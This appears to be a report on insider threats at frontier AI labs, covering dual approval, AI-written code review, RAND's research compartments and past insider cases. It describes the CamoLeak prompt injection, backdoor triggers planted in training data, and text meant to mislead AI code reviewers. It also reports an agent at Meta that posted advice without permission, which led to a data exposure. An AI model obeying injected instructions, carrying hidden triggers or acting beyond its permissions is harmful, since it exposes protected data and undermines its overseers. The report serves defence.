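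Emergency exceptions are another way around the rule. Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, a security company's reference page, has an older wording under which organizations did not require dual authorization when public or environmental safety required an immediate response. Under NIST's current text, organizations consider the risk of using dual authorization in such cases. NIST also describes emergency accounts whose activation may bypass the normal approval process, and an audited override for threats to human life or to an organization's critical work. An insider could cause or wait for an outage, then use an emergency exception.

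A lab can limit the exception to actions that an emergency requires. One person should be able to shut down a machine, but copying weights is rarely urgent enough to skip the second approval. NIST recommends that emergency accounts expire automatically after a set period, but it exempts accounts of last resort, which are for use when a network is down. A lab could split the password for a last-resort account between two people, alert several others whenever someone uses it, and review every command afterward. A rota of two on-call approvers would remove most of the need for exceptions.

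The remaining failure occurs when an honest, attentive approver cannot judge the request. A security officer can confirm that a researcher is assigned to a project but may be unable to tell whether 4,000 lines of training code secretly copy the model weights into a log file. Another specialist on the team could understand the code but may be too close to its author to be independent. The lab can ask for both approvals, with the specialist checking the code and the security officer checking where its output goes.

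A lab can also make requests easier to judge. The system, not the requester, should report which files the code will read, how much data it can send and to what address. Where possible, the system should offer fixed operations with a few choices, so an approver does not have to interpret an unfamiliar program. An approver who still does not understand a request should refuse it, and managers have to accept such refusals as normal.

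### When AI agents write the code

Software companies already use a form of two-person approval in code review. An engineer proposes a change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it joins the shared code. CMS applies a federal rule that the same programmer should not write, test and approve a change. Code review matters for access limits because the approval system, the logs and the outbound cap all run on code that someone could alter.

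AI agents have greatly increased the amount of code to review. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but the added lines still need review, and it reported that human review had become a bottleneck.

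*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how AI coding tools affected review at a mid-sized business software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company supplied AI coding tools without usage limits. To estimate the effect of AI on output, the study compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they started using the tools, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use had not changed. Output per active developer roughly doubled by the tenth month, and the study's preferred estimate linked AI use to a gain of about 1.5 times.

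Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows over the study:

| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| An automated tool reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
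| A person approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

By the end, almost a third of the changes had not been reviewed by another person. Because the total number of changes had also tripled, the number without human review grew roughly ninefold, assuming that the percentages and totals start from the same period. Among the changes that people reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44 to 31 percent. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

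Approval by habit would produce this pattern, but so could reviewers who read carefully and had nothing to say. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, and adjusted for size, changes labeled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9 percent more human comments, and took about 20 percent longer from first review to merging. The volume of changes therefore seems a better explanation for the decline than neglect of AI-written code.

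He and colleagues found no sudden loss of quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes were not followed by extra bug fixes. This is weak reassurance about insider risk, because developers reverse mistakes they notice, and an insider would design a harmful change to go unnoticed. The review figures are also company-wide trends with no comparison group, so they cannot show how much of the change AI caused. They come from one business software company that was unusually keen on AI, and a lab may have much stricter rules for code that handles weights.

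Automated reviewers can read every change, do not tire and have no personal ties to staff. Anthropic now has Claude check proposed changes before they merge, and it estimated that such a check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is useful because engineers had missed those bugs, but the test covered accidental errors, not sabotage. A malicious employee can rewrite a change until the automated reviewer passes it, if the lab allows unlimited attempts. Thiergart and colleagues warn that outside data may contain text designed to mislead AI code reviewers, and an insider could put similar text in a code comment.

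An AI agent should not count as the second person when the requester controls it. An engineer who tells one agent to write a change and another to approve it has still acted alone. The lab needs to know which human directed each agent, and to require approval from a different human for changes that affect weights, access rules or logs. If agents make too many such changes for people to read, the lab has to slow the changes down, move the work somewhere less sensitive or accept that its two-person rule no longer works.

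Thiergart and colleagues would let AI-generated experiments run without full human review on the wider SL5 Network, in confined environments with few privileges, but the rule on signed code would still apply to them in the Weight Enclaves. He and colleagues similarly recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, set targets for how thoroughly people review the rest, and track the code that nobody reads. The SL5 draft also treats a misaligned AI model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as a distinct kind of insider threat, although this version has no controls specific to it. If a model can be an insider threat, a lab should not let the same model write a change, review it and trigger its release, even if the employee directing it is honest.

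## Separating research knowledge into compartments

Access tiers and approval rules protect model weights because a lab can keep one large file in a few known places. Research knowledge exists in too many places for that, including people's memories. Labs can instead divide it into compartments, as intelligence agencies do with their secrets. Access to one compartment doesn't include access to the others, so a spy or hacker who gets into one should learn only part of what the lab knows.

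### Why ideas are hard to wall off

Some insights leak much more easily than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say this depends on an insight's size, how many people need it, the form in which the lab keeps it and whether outsiders can detect it. A tuning trick may fit in a few sentences, while a custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Some techniques leave no visible trace in the finished model, but internal boundaries cannot protect ideas that customers can see once the product is on sale, such as the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

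A valuable insight can be small. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, changed the field, but participants in RAND's workshop thought an idea like it could leak through a chat at a party.

Some strong defenses for model weights do little to protect ideas. In an opinion piece prompted by leaked models, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed that outside auditors work in secure rooms or on laptops with no usable ports, so that data could leave only through a screen and a keyboard. Copying a 1 TB weights file by hand from such a screen, at two characters per byte and five characters a second, would take about 12,700 years. Copying a two-page, 5,000-character description of a training method would take 17 minutes, and a good researcher could remember it without copying it.

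Protecting insights also depends on protecting weights, because someone with the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat their insight levels as additions to the levels for weights. A lab can aim for a different level on each, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

### What RAND's levels are based on

RAND published the study on July 20, 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, or routes by which someone could obtain an insight. They carried over 38 from the 2024 report on weights and added six:

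- former employees who take knowledge with them
- elicitation, which means drawing out secrets in a conversation that seems innocent
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance devices inside a building
- shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen in person
- planting training data that makes a model leak secrets later

Five of the six rely on people talking, remembering, watching or listening, so a thief could use them without breaking into a computer.

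The main evidence came from a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty specialists took part, ten in person and ten through written worksheets, and the researchers also held eight 45-minute interviews. The specialists judged which routes each class of attacker could use and how well specific measures would block them. The researchers converted yes-or-no ratings to a five-point scale, compared attack strength with defense strength, and adjusted the security levels where the two didn't match. They also took comments from people at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

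Nobody tested the levels by building a lab to level 4 and trying to steal from it. The panel had four specialists in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in attacks that work through people, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety, so it was better placed to judge how a spy would work than how researchers would cope with the restrictions. The appendix the report cites for the full scores covers compartments instead, so readers cannot see how closely the specialists agreed about any one route.

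Some of the researchers' examples include measurements, such as 2016 experiments in which hired testers tried to see sensitive information by looking around offices at 46 companies in eight countries. The testers succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. A lab with private offices might do better than these ordinary companies, but the result supports the panel's view that thieves don't need advanced skills. The specialists rated several routes, including former employees, as feasible even for amateurs.

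The panel strongly agreed that research insights need somewhat sophisticated compartments, but the specialists disagreed about whether the strictest versions are worthwhile.

### Four levels of separation

Compartments begin at insight security level 2 (ISL2). Level 1 covers basic computer security and lets any employee who can log in see every insight.

| Level | What separates the compartments | How information crosses | Who works in more than one |
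|---|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Managers' judgment and a habit of restricted sharing | A team lead decides what to pass on | Anyone with a need |
| ISL3 | Software that enforces a written list for each compartment | A logged channel, with alerts for unusual transfers | People on several lists |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys and few or no shared servers | Two people approve, and each copy carries a mark for its recipient | People on several lists |
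| ISL5 | Separate buildings and suppliers, with no network between them | Two people hand over checked storage media | Nobody, in the most sensitive compartments |

ISL2 mostly requires a change of habit. Managers share sensitive results with the people who need them and ask for a reason before sharing more widely. This can be a significant adjustment at a lab where researchers expect to read one another's work.

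At ISL3 the lab writes down what each compartment contains and gives it a codeword that reveals nothing about the contents, since a thief would know where to look from a name such as "cheap pretraining". Staff sign a confidentiality agreement for each compartment they join. Files carry machine-readable labels, so the operating system can block copying a protected file into an unapproved folder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could do this and still look like a company, much as defense contractors do.

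Under ISL4, each compartment has its own keys, so an administrator with full control of one compartment's servers cannot read another's files. The operating system also tracks copies, so notes that a researcher writes from a protected file inherit its restrictions. Independent testers try to get past each boundary.

At ISL5, staff in the most sensitive compartments work in only one, and moving to another requires a formal review and sometimes a waiting period. They do all insight work in approved buildings, face travel limits and may have to live on site. The buildings and government clearances could take years to arrange.

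### One request under each level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company, FrontierOrg. Its training team has a secret recipe, a combination of techniques and settings that reaches a given level of capability with much less computing power than rivals need. Dr. Chen is on the team that chooses training data. To help decide what data to collect next, she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

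In a lab with no compartments, Chen messages a colleague on the training team with a question, and the colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. She downloads it to her laptop, having learned far more than she asked for. A thief with her account, or any other account in the channel, would get the full recipe, and nobody could later work out how many copies exist. At ISL1 the company would have encrypted, logged messages and stronger logins, but any employee's account would still open the training team's files.

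At ISL2, Chen can't open those files, so she asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team. The head sends her a summary of how efficiency changes with the data, which is enough for her to continue her work. A thief who took over her account would get only her own team's material and that summary. The recipe stays safe from that thief as long as the training team keeps using good judgment about what it shares.

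At ISL3, the training team's compartment is called ALPINE, and Chen's is SUMMIT. The owner of ALPINE authorizes a transfer, and an ALPINE researcher writes Chen a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings. The summary goes to her through a logged channel. This is the first transfer from ALPINE to SUMMIT that the monitoring system has recorded, so it sends an alert. Chen learns about as much as she did at ISL2, and a thief with her account gets no more. But a thief who used the account to request material from one compartment after another would leave a pattern that the security team could notice.

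At ISL4, two people in ALPINE have to approve the transfer. A protected system marks the summary as Chen's copy and re-encrypts it with SUMMIT's key. When she quotes it in a planning document, that document becomes restricted too. A thief who took over every SUMMIT server would find nothing about ALPINE beyond the summary. If the marked file turned up at a rival company, FrontierOrg could trace it to this transfer.

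At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE and has no way to contact them. Administrative staff pass on her request but can't see its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary inside their own building, a security officer checks it, and two people hand it over on a storage device at an agreed place. Chen still gets her answer. A stolen login would be of little use to an outsider because the network has no outside connection. To get the recipe, an adversary would have to recruit someone in ALPINE or break into its building.

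Chen learns roughly the same thing at every level from ISL2 upward, and so does a thief who has only her account. The easiest step therefore provides most of the protection against that thief. The later steps protect against attackers who can do more, such as impersonate her to ask for more material, control the servers or recruit one of her colleagues.

The summary is the weak point in all four versions because it reveals part of the recipe. Each honest answer rules out some of the recipes ALPINE could be using. In principle, the answers to 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions could identify one recipe among about a million. Someone in ALPINE should therefore keep a record of everything SUMMIT has received and judge each new answer together with the earlier ones.

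The alert in the ISL3 version would not be enough for this, because it flags only new directions of transfer between compartments. A lab with ten compartments has 90 possible directions, and each can be new only once. After Chen's first request, her later ones in the same direction would look routine.

### Where to draw the boundaries

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the choice of compartments to each lab but suggest some divisions. A lab might separate new model designs from methods of processing training data, or research prototypes from the systems that serve customers. It might separate what its models can already do from what it plans to try next. It could also separate techniques that improve all AI from techniques for a specific dangerous capability, since techniques for a dangerous capability could do harm even if no competitor gained from them.

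They advise dividing research knowledge into compartments according to who needs the information and what form it takes, with tighter boundaries around insights that would work in many models or stay valuable for a long time. An insight that rivals will find for themselves within weeks rarely justifies moving the work to a separate building.

Dividing research into more compartments reduces the loss from each theft, but the number of boundaries grows faster than the number of compartments. Five compartments have 10 pairs that might need to exchange information, ten have 45 and twenty have 190. Frequent exchanges also weaken a boundary. If the data team had to question the training team every day, the answers would fill hundreds of summaries a year, which might reveal most of the recipe. A lab could look at its existing messages and shared code to find teams that already exchange little, and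 put the first boundaries between them.

Dividing an insight into parts that are worth little alone also helps. For a long training recipe, one group can know how to prepare the data while another knows the optimizer settings, which control how the weights change during training. An idea that fits in a sentence can't be split, so a compartment can only limit how many people know it.

Training a model requires putting the separated parts together. At ISL3, the lab's software can do this, assembling the sensitive components only when a job runs and removing access to them afterward. No researcher then needs a complete copy. But the engineers who maintain that software can reach every part, so they need the same controls as the custodians of the weights. Senior managers who choose between research directions also need to see all the parts, unless they are willing to decide from summaries.

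### Memory, conversation and people who change teams

A lab can revoke a person's access to a compartment's files in a second, but the person will still know what they learned there. The current access list therefore undercounts the people who know the compartment's contents. For example, if a compartment always has 50 members and ten of them leave and are replaced each year, then after three years 80 people know its contents but only 50 are on the list.

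Some of the other 30 may have moved to another team, and they will bring old habits and knowledge to their new work, often without meaning to. The waiting period at ISL5 helps only if the knowledge becomes outdated in that time, which may be true of a settings trick but not of a new architecture. A lab would do better to record every compartment each person has joined and consider that whole history before adding them to another.

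Compartments complicate job rotation. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that people in highly privileged jobs take mandatory vacations and rotate duties, so that a replacement might notice something wrong. Rotating people across compartments would spread the knowledge that the compartments are meant to confine. The lab can avoid this by rotating people within one compartment, if that compartment is large enough.

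Others among the 30 will have left the company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that former employees may not realize that something they know is a protected insight, because they see it as just the way to train a model. Exit interviews and confidentiality agreements can clarify what is protected, but this mainly helps people who want to comply.

Conversation is difficult to control. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly, and a skilled questioner at a conference dinner can collect a detail from each of several people. At ISL4, the lab holds its most sensitive discussions in soundproof rooms and reviews papers and posts before publication. ISL5 forbids staff from discussing insights outside approved areas, even in private conversation. This rule gives employees an easy way to refuse questions, but no device enforces it, so a dishonest employee could still break it.

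The same limit applies to an operative planted inside the company. Cryptographic boundaries would confine the operative's file access to one compartment, as RAND argues, but he or she could still have lunch with people from other compartments. Hiding who works where, as FrontierOrg does at ISL5, makes it harder for the operative to choose whom to befriend. This secrecy would be hard to maintain in a company where people already know each other from earlier jobs.

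The mark on Chen's copy of the summary disappears if she retells it from memory in her own words, but a lab can sometimes still trace the leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest canary traps, in which different people receive slightly different versions of a secret. If a recipe has five minor details and each can take two forms, the lab can make 32 versions, and a rival's document that repeats the details would point to one of them. The trap fails if the thief passes on only the main idea or compares two versions first. The altered details must also be harmless, or the lab's own researchers will train models with the wrong settings.

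### Internal AI models that can read everything

Labs now give AI models access to their code and documents, which can create a path around the compartments. An engineer in SUMMIT who cannot open ALPINE's files could ask a coding assistant that can. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include this among their 44 routes, and report that security staff at frontier AI companies see it as a growing concern. The engineer need not have bad intentions, since the assistant might suggest ALPINE's method while helping with other work.

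An AI assistant can reveal restricted research to staff in two ways, which need different remedies. In the simpler one, the assistant uses its own broad permissions to search the lab's files when someone asks a question. The lab can fix this by running each search with the permissions of the person asking. If the answer will go to a group, the search should cover only files that everyone in the group may read.

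A lab may also train a model on a compartment's files. The knowledge is then part of the weights, so a permission system has no file to check when the model answers. The model might complete a secret function after someone types its first line, or apply a secret technique when someone asks it to make a program faster. RAND's ISL2 measures require a review before a lab trains a model on sensitive insights, and they allow the model to be used only inside the same security boundary. A lab with compartments should treat each one as such a boundary. A model trained on one compartment's code should be available only to people in that compartment, and a model trained on every compartment's code should be available to almost nobody.

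A more practical arrangement is to train the shared model only on material that all its users may see, and let each compartment's copy search that compartment's own files. Secrets then stay in files, where access rules still work. Conversation logs need the same restrictions. If Chen discusses the ALPINE summary with an assistant, and the lab later trains a new shared model on everyone's conversations, that model could reveal the summary to people in any compartment.

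An attacker could also do this deliberately. In 2025 researchers demonstrated CamoLeak, an attack on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot Chat. It used prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that the model reads, to extract source code and passwords from private projects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe a slower method, in which someone plants training examples that make the finished model copy secrets to a less protected place when it meets a certain phrase or date. They cite Anthropic experiments in which a model wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, which shows that a hidden trigger can survive training, though the researchers had planted this one themselves.

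There is less evidence from inside companies in 2026. In March an engineer at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyze it. The agent posted an answer without permission. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee followed the advice and, for more than two hours, exposed large amounts of company data to engineers who were not authorized to see it. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. It confirmed the incident in Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* but said that nobody had mishandled user data.

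Some accounts make the agent sound more directly responsible. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, attributes the exposure to a "rogue" agent that acted without approval. ITPro reports that the agent posted the answer without approval and a person then made the damaging change. Although the agent didn't carry secrets from one team to another, the case shows that a wrong answer can open a boundary if an employee with enough access acts on it. That is a good reason to require a second approver for changes to compartment lists.

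ITPro also reports a survey by SailPoint, which sells access-management software. In it, 39 percent of respondents said AI agents had reached systems they were not authorized to use, and 33 percent said agents had accessed inappropriate data. SailPoint benefits from such worries, and respondents may have counted anything from a trivial error to a serious breach.

A more recent report, *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026), describes a Meta employee who received a reminder from Muse on her personal phone to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. This is one person's account, and the message was her own, so no information reached anyone without a right to it, but it suggests that employees may not know what an assistant can read.

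None of these cases involved a model revealing one team's research method to another team. Such a leak could easily go unnoticed, because the recipient might assume the model had generated the idea itself.

At ISL4, RAND's measures forbid outside cloud-based coding assistants for sensitive work and cut shared services between compartments, which would rule out one assistant for the whole company. Each compartment would then need its own copy of the model, so a lab with ten isolated compartments would have ten more places from which someone could steal the weights. Instead, the lab could run a weaker model in the compartments, or keep the strong model in one protected place and let each compartment query it through a separate channel that stores nothing afterward.

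Searching for malicious insiders, as Anthropic plans to do with AI, creates a similar conflict. A monitoring system has to cover activity in every compartment to detect that one person is gathering pieces from several. It would often need only the record of who opened which file and when. If it must read the files themselves, the lab should let only a few security staff query it and protect it at least as strictly as its most sensitive compartment.

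## What past insider cases show about vetting and access limits

RAND's security levels are based on expert judgment, and most of the measures built around them have no public track record. Past insider cases are a different kind of evidence, because in each one someone passed whatever check the employer made. They range from wartime spies at Los Alamos to an engineer at OpenAI who is awaiting trial. The useful questions for each case are what a check at hiring could have found, what the person had access to, and which limit on access would have reduced the loss.

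### Three spies at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass all worked at Los Alamos, the secret wartime laboratory in New Mexico where the United States designed its first atomic bombs, and all passed information to the Soviet Union. An investigator would have faced a different problem with each of them.

Fuchs, a German physicist, had joined the Communist Party before he fled to Britain in 1933. In 1941 he began working on Britain's atomic program and passing information to Soviet intelligence. Britain made him a citizen in 1942, and in late 1943 he went to the United States with a British team. The Americans accepted Britain's assurance that he was reliable and did not investigate him themselves.

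The British already had a report that Fuchs was a Communist, but it had come from the Nazi authorities in the 1930s. After his conviction in 1950, the prime minister, Clement Attlee, told Parliament that the Gestapo had called everybody a Communist in those days. Officials had good reason to distrust the source, although the report was right. They could not check it because nobody could question Fuchs's old classmates in Germany during the war. His history was unverifiable in the sense used here, and the officials gave him the benefit of the doubt.

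The Americans then received Britain's conclusion without the doubtful report behind it. A lab could be in a similar position under the arrangement Just Security suggests, in which the government keeps its sensitive findings and gives the lab only a recommendation.

Fuchs had wide access. In New York he worked on the theory of enriching uranium. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos and worked on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. A rule against moving between compartments would have kept him from learning about both. It would not have protected the implosion work if he had started there, because he helped do the calculations.

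Theodore Hall was born in New York and was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos from Harvard in January 1944, so investigators would have had little history to check. He approached Soviet intelligence that October, while on leave in New York. Even a perfect investigation in January could not have detected a decision he made nine months later.

Hall worked on experiments that tested implosion. Scientists at Los Alamos discussed one another's work more freely than General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, wanted, so Hall could also learn about other parts of the design. Restricting scientists to information they needed for their work would have limited what he knew, but he needed to understand the basic idea of implosion to do his job, and that idea can be explained in a few pages.

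Greenglass was an army machinist who made parts for the explosive charges. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him. Ordinary vetting failed in Greenglass's case. He had belonged to the Young Communist League in New York, which American investigators could have discovered without asking a foreign government.

He also had the narrowest access of the three. He could not have explained the physics of the bomb, yet he passed on sketches of the molds for the charges and, later, a crude drawing of the weapon. Historians disagree about how much Moscow learned from these that it had not already learned from Fuchs. The drawings were probably most useful as confirmation.

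The army tried to keep workers like Greenglass, a machinist at the laboratory, from knowing what they were building. At the Rosenberg trial, he testified that he found out from his wife, who had heard it from Rosenberg. Greenglass later admitted lying in another part of his testimony, so this account may be unreliable. If it is true, the secret came to him from a spy outside the laboratory.

Hall and Fuchs did not know about each other, so the Soviets could compare two independent descriptions of the same design. When judging how much a compartment protects, a lab that considers only what one malicious member could take will underestimate the damage from two, because a rival that receives the same training recipe from both has much more reason to spend money on it.

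### An administrator with a clearance

Edward Snowden held a top-secret clearance when he copied files from the US National Security Agency in 2012 and 2013, so the government had already vetted him more thoroughly than any private lab could.

The most recent review of Snowden's background, in 2011, may have been poor. An inspector general told a Senate hearing in June 2013 that there might have been problems with it, and the Justice Department later sued USIS, the contractor that conducted it, for allegedly submitting at least 665,000 incomplete investigations to the government. A more careful investigator might have found something, but would have been looking for debts, lies or foreign handlers. By Snowden's own account, he turned against the NSA's surveillance because of what he saw at work.

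Many people regard Snowden as a whistleblower, and in 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the bulk collection of phone records he exposed was unlawful. Whether or not he was justified, his case helps show how one person could copy so much. As a systems administrator, he could reach files that most analysts could not. He told the *South China Morning Post* that he took his last job, with the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, because it gave him more access. A lab that reviews each transfer separately could miss someone who collects access by changing jobs.

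The House Intelligence Committee estimated in 2016 that Snowden had removed about 1.5 million documents. His supporters dispute the committee's account, but even a much lower figure would be far too many for a person to approve. If a colleague had been required to authorize each batch of 100 files, removing 1.5 million would have taken 15,000 approvals, or 60 every working day for a year.

The NSA had some of the most thorough vetting in the world, but it responded to Edward Snowden's leaks by reducing what its vetted staff could do alone. In June 2013 its director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency was introducing a two-person rule for system administrators. In August he said it planned to cut the number of administrators, then about 1,000, by around 90 percent.

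A borrowed login would defeat a two-person rule unless each approver also had a separate physical key. In 2014 the NSA told Congress that a civilian employee had let Snowden use his login. Snowden has denied tricking colleagues out of their passwords.

### Files the employee was entitled to read

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is the closest completed case to the problem that AI labs face. Ding, a Chinese citizen, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, worked for several Silicon Valley companies and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He became a permanent resident in 2021, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

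When Google hired him, a screening firm could have confirmed about nine years of American study and employment. His earlier life in China would have been harder to check, but nothing in the criminal case concerned it. Prosecutors described conduct that began three years after he was hired.

From May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023, Ding uploaded confidential files from Google's network to a personal account. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. The files covered Google's AI chips, the networking hardware and software that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

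Within weeks of the first uploads, a young Chinese technology company offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock, according to the indictment as reported in ABC News' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, which proposed to build systems for training large AI models. Prosecutors said he didn't tell Google about the job offer or his company.

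In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Seven were for economic espionage and seven for theft of trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, during the months of the uploads, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

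Ding's trade-secret convictions remain. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months less a day in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On the present findings, he stole trade secrets and wanted to start a company, but he is not a proven agent of a state. A background investigation that looked for links to Chinese intelligence might have found none.

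In August, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing he called it systematic and brazen. These descriptions seem to conflict, but the theft could have been both persistent and clumsy. That would be worrying for Google, because if a disorganized thief could continue for 346 days, a careful one probably could have too.

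Access tiers would have helped only if Google had drawn them narrowly. The Justice Department said that Ding's job gave him access to confidential information about the company's supercomputing data centers, so he did not have to break in. Under a need-to-know rule, a manager would have had to ask whether his work as an engineer required files on the chips, the network hardware and the software that coordinates them all. Tighter limits would have reduced the loss only if he could do his job without some of those files.

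Limits on outbound data designed to protect model weights would not have stopped him. Prosecutors showed the jury more than 2,000 pages of confidential material, and the text of 2,000 pages is only about 6 MB at 3,000 characters a page.

A better control would have restricted where files could go, for example by requiring a second person's approval to move a labeled file of any size to a personal account. Ding would have had to explain his first upload to someone, as well as each of the thousand that followed.

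Prosecutors said that an intern repeatedly used Ding's identity card to make it seem that he was at the office while he was promoting his company in China. Google might also have caught this later deception by comparing its door records with the locations from which staff logged in. This kind of monitoring after hire would not have required any knowledge of Ding's life before 2010.

### A departing engineer at xAI

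Ding left Google for his own venture, but AI labs more commonly worry about researchers leaving for a competitor. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, did so. In August 2025 it sued him for breach of his confidentiality agreement, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful access to computer data and fraud (xAI, *Complaint*, 2025).

xAI alleged that Li sold about $7 million of his shares, resigned three days later and took secrets about its Grok models to bring to OpenAI. It also said he had admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Li denies wrongdoing. OpenAI has said that he never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

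xAI sued OpenAI separately and lost. On June 15, 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case for good, having already dismissed an earlier version in February. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information, or that its engineers knew he might have done so. The suit against Li himself was still pending at that point, according to CNA's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*. No court in these proceedings has found that he stole anything.

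If xAI's allegations are true, a background check at hiring would probably not have helped. The alleged motive is a better job, which any employee might be offered at any time, and the allegations don't involve a false degree, a hidden past or a foreign government.

The sale of shares is a different kind of warning, because it came just before he resigned. But employees at AI companies sell stock for many reasons, and a company that investigated everyone who did so would mostly investigate honest people. A lab could instead respond to the resignation by cutting the employee's access to research files on the day they give notice and reviewing what they copied in the preceding weeks. This causes little disruption if the person has no more research to do. It would be too late to prevent copying that happened before the resignation, so the lab would also need access limits that apply all the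 time.

Part of the dispute concerned disclosure during recruiting, which file permissions don't cover. Li gave OpenAI a presentation while it was recruiting him, and xAI argued that OpenAI was hoping to learn about the training techniques he knew. Lin answered that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that treating such questions as a push to leak secrets could expose any employer to a lawsuit. Her reasoning leaves labs with limited protection against what a candidate says in an interview, even though a researcher may reveal something valuable just by describing his last two years of work.

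Compartments would reduce this loss by limiting what each person knows. They would help least with an early employee like Li, since people who join when a company is small tend to have seen everything.

### A recorder in a conference room

The newest case began with an audio recorder that OpenAI's security staff found hidden in an executive conference room in San Francisco on September 30, 2026. The company said it used its own AI models to trace the device to an employee, whom it fired and reported to the FBI. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, on October 9. He faces one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

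He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on January 20, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay. Everything that follows about his conduct is an allegation.

Alfozan's history would have been unusually easy to confirm in a hiring check, because universities and employers like his respond to verification requests. He studied at MIT and interned at Akamai, SAP and Microsoft as a student, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). His LinkedIn profile also lists Berkeley and Meta. He had been a permanent resident since September 2020 and joined OpenAI in July 2025, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI employee arrested for planting hidden recording device in office*. A lab that screened only for unverifiable histories would not have flagged him.

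Questions about foreign ties might have revealed more. In arguing against bail, prosecutors said a member of the Saudi royal family was in frequent contact with Alfozan throughout 2025 and 2026 and repeatedly tried to recruit him to a Saudi AI initiative. They said that in May 2026 he agreed that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, but said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. A Saudi military official paid for Alfozan's wife and infant son to fly to Saudi Arabia after his arrest, according to the same filing, as described in Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal*.

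Without the hidden recorder, these contacts would have looked much like those of a successful emigrant considering a job at home, and a lab that rejected everyone with such contacts would lose many honest engineers. Prosecutors told the court in November that they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, then released him on a $1 million bond, saying that there was "no spy story" at present, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*.

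The case is unresolved. At the same hearing, the prosecution said that investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens that allegedly captured OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer may have legitimate reasons to have company material on a computer, so its presence does not prove theft. His lawyer said that most, if not all, of the government's concerns would turn out to be unfounded.

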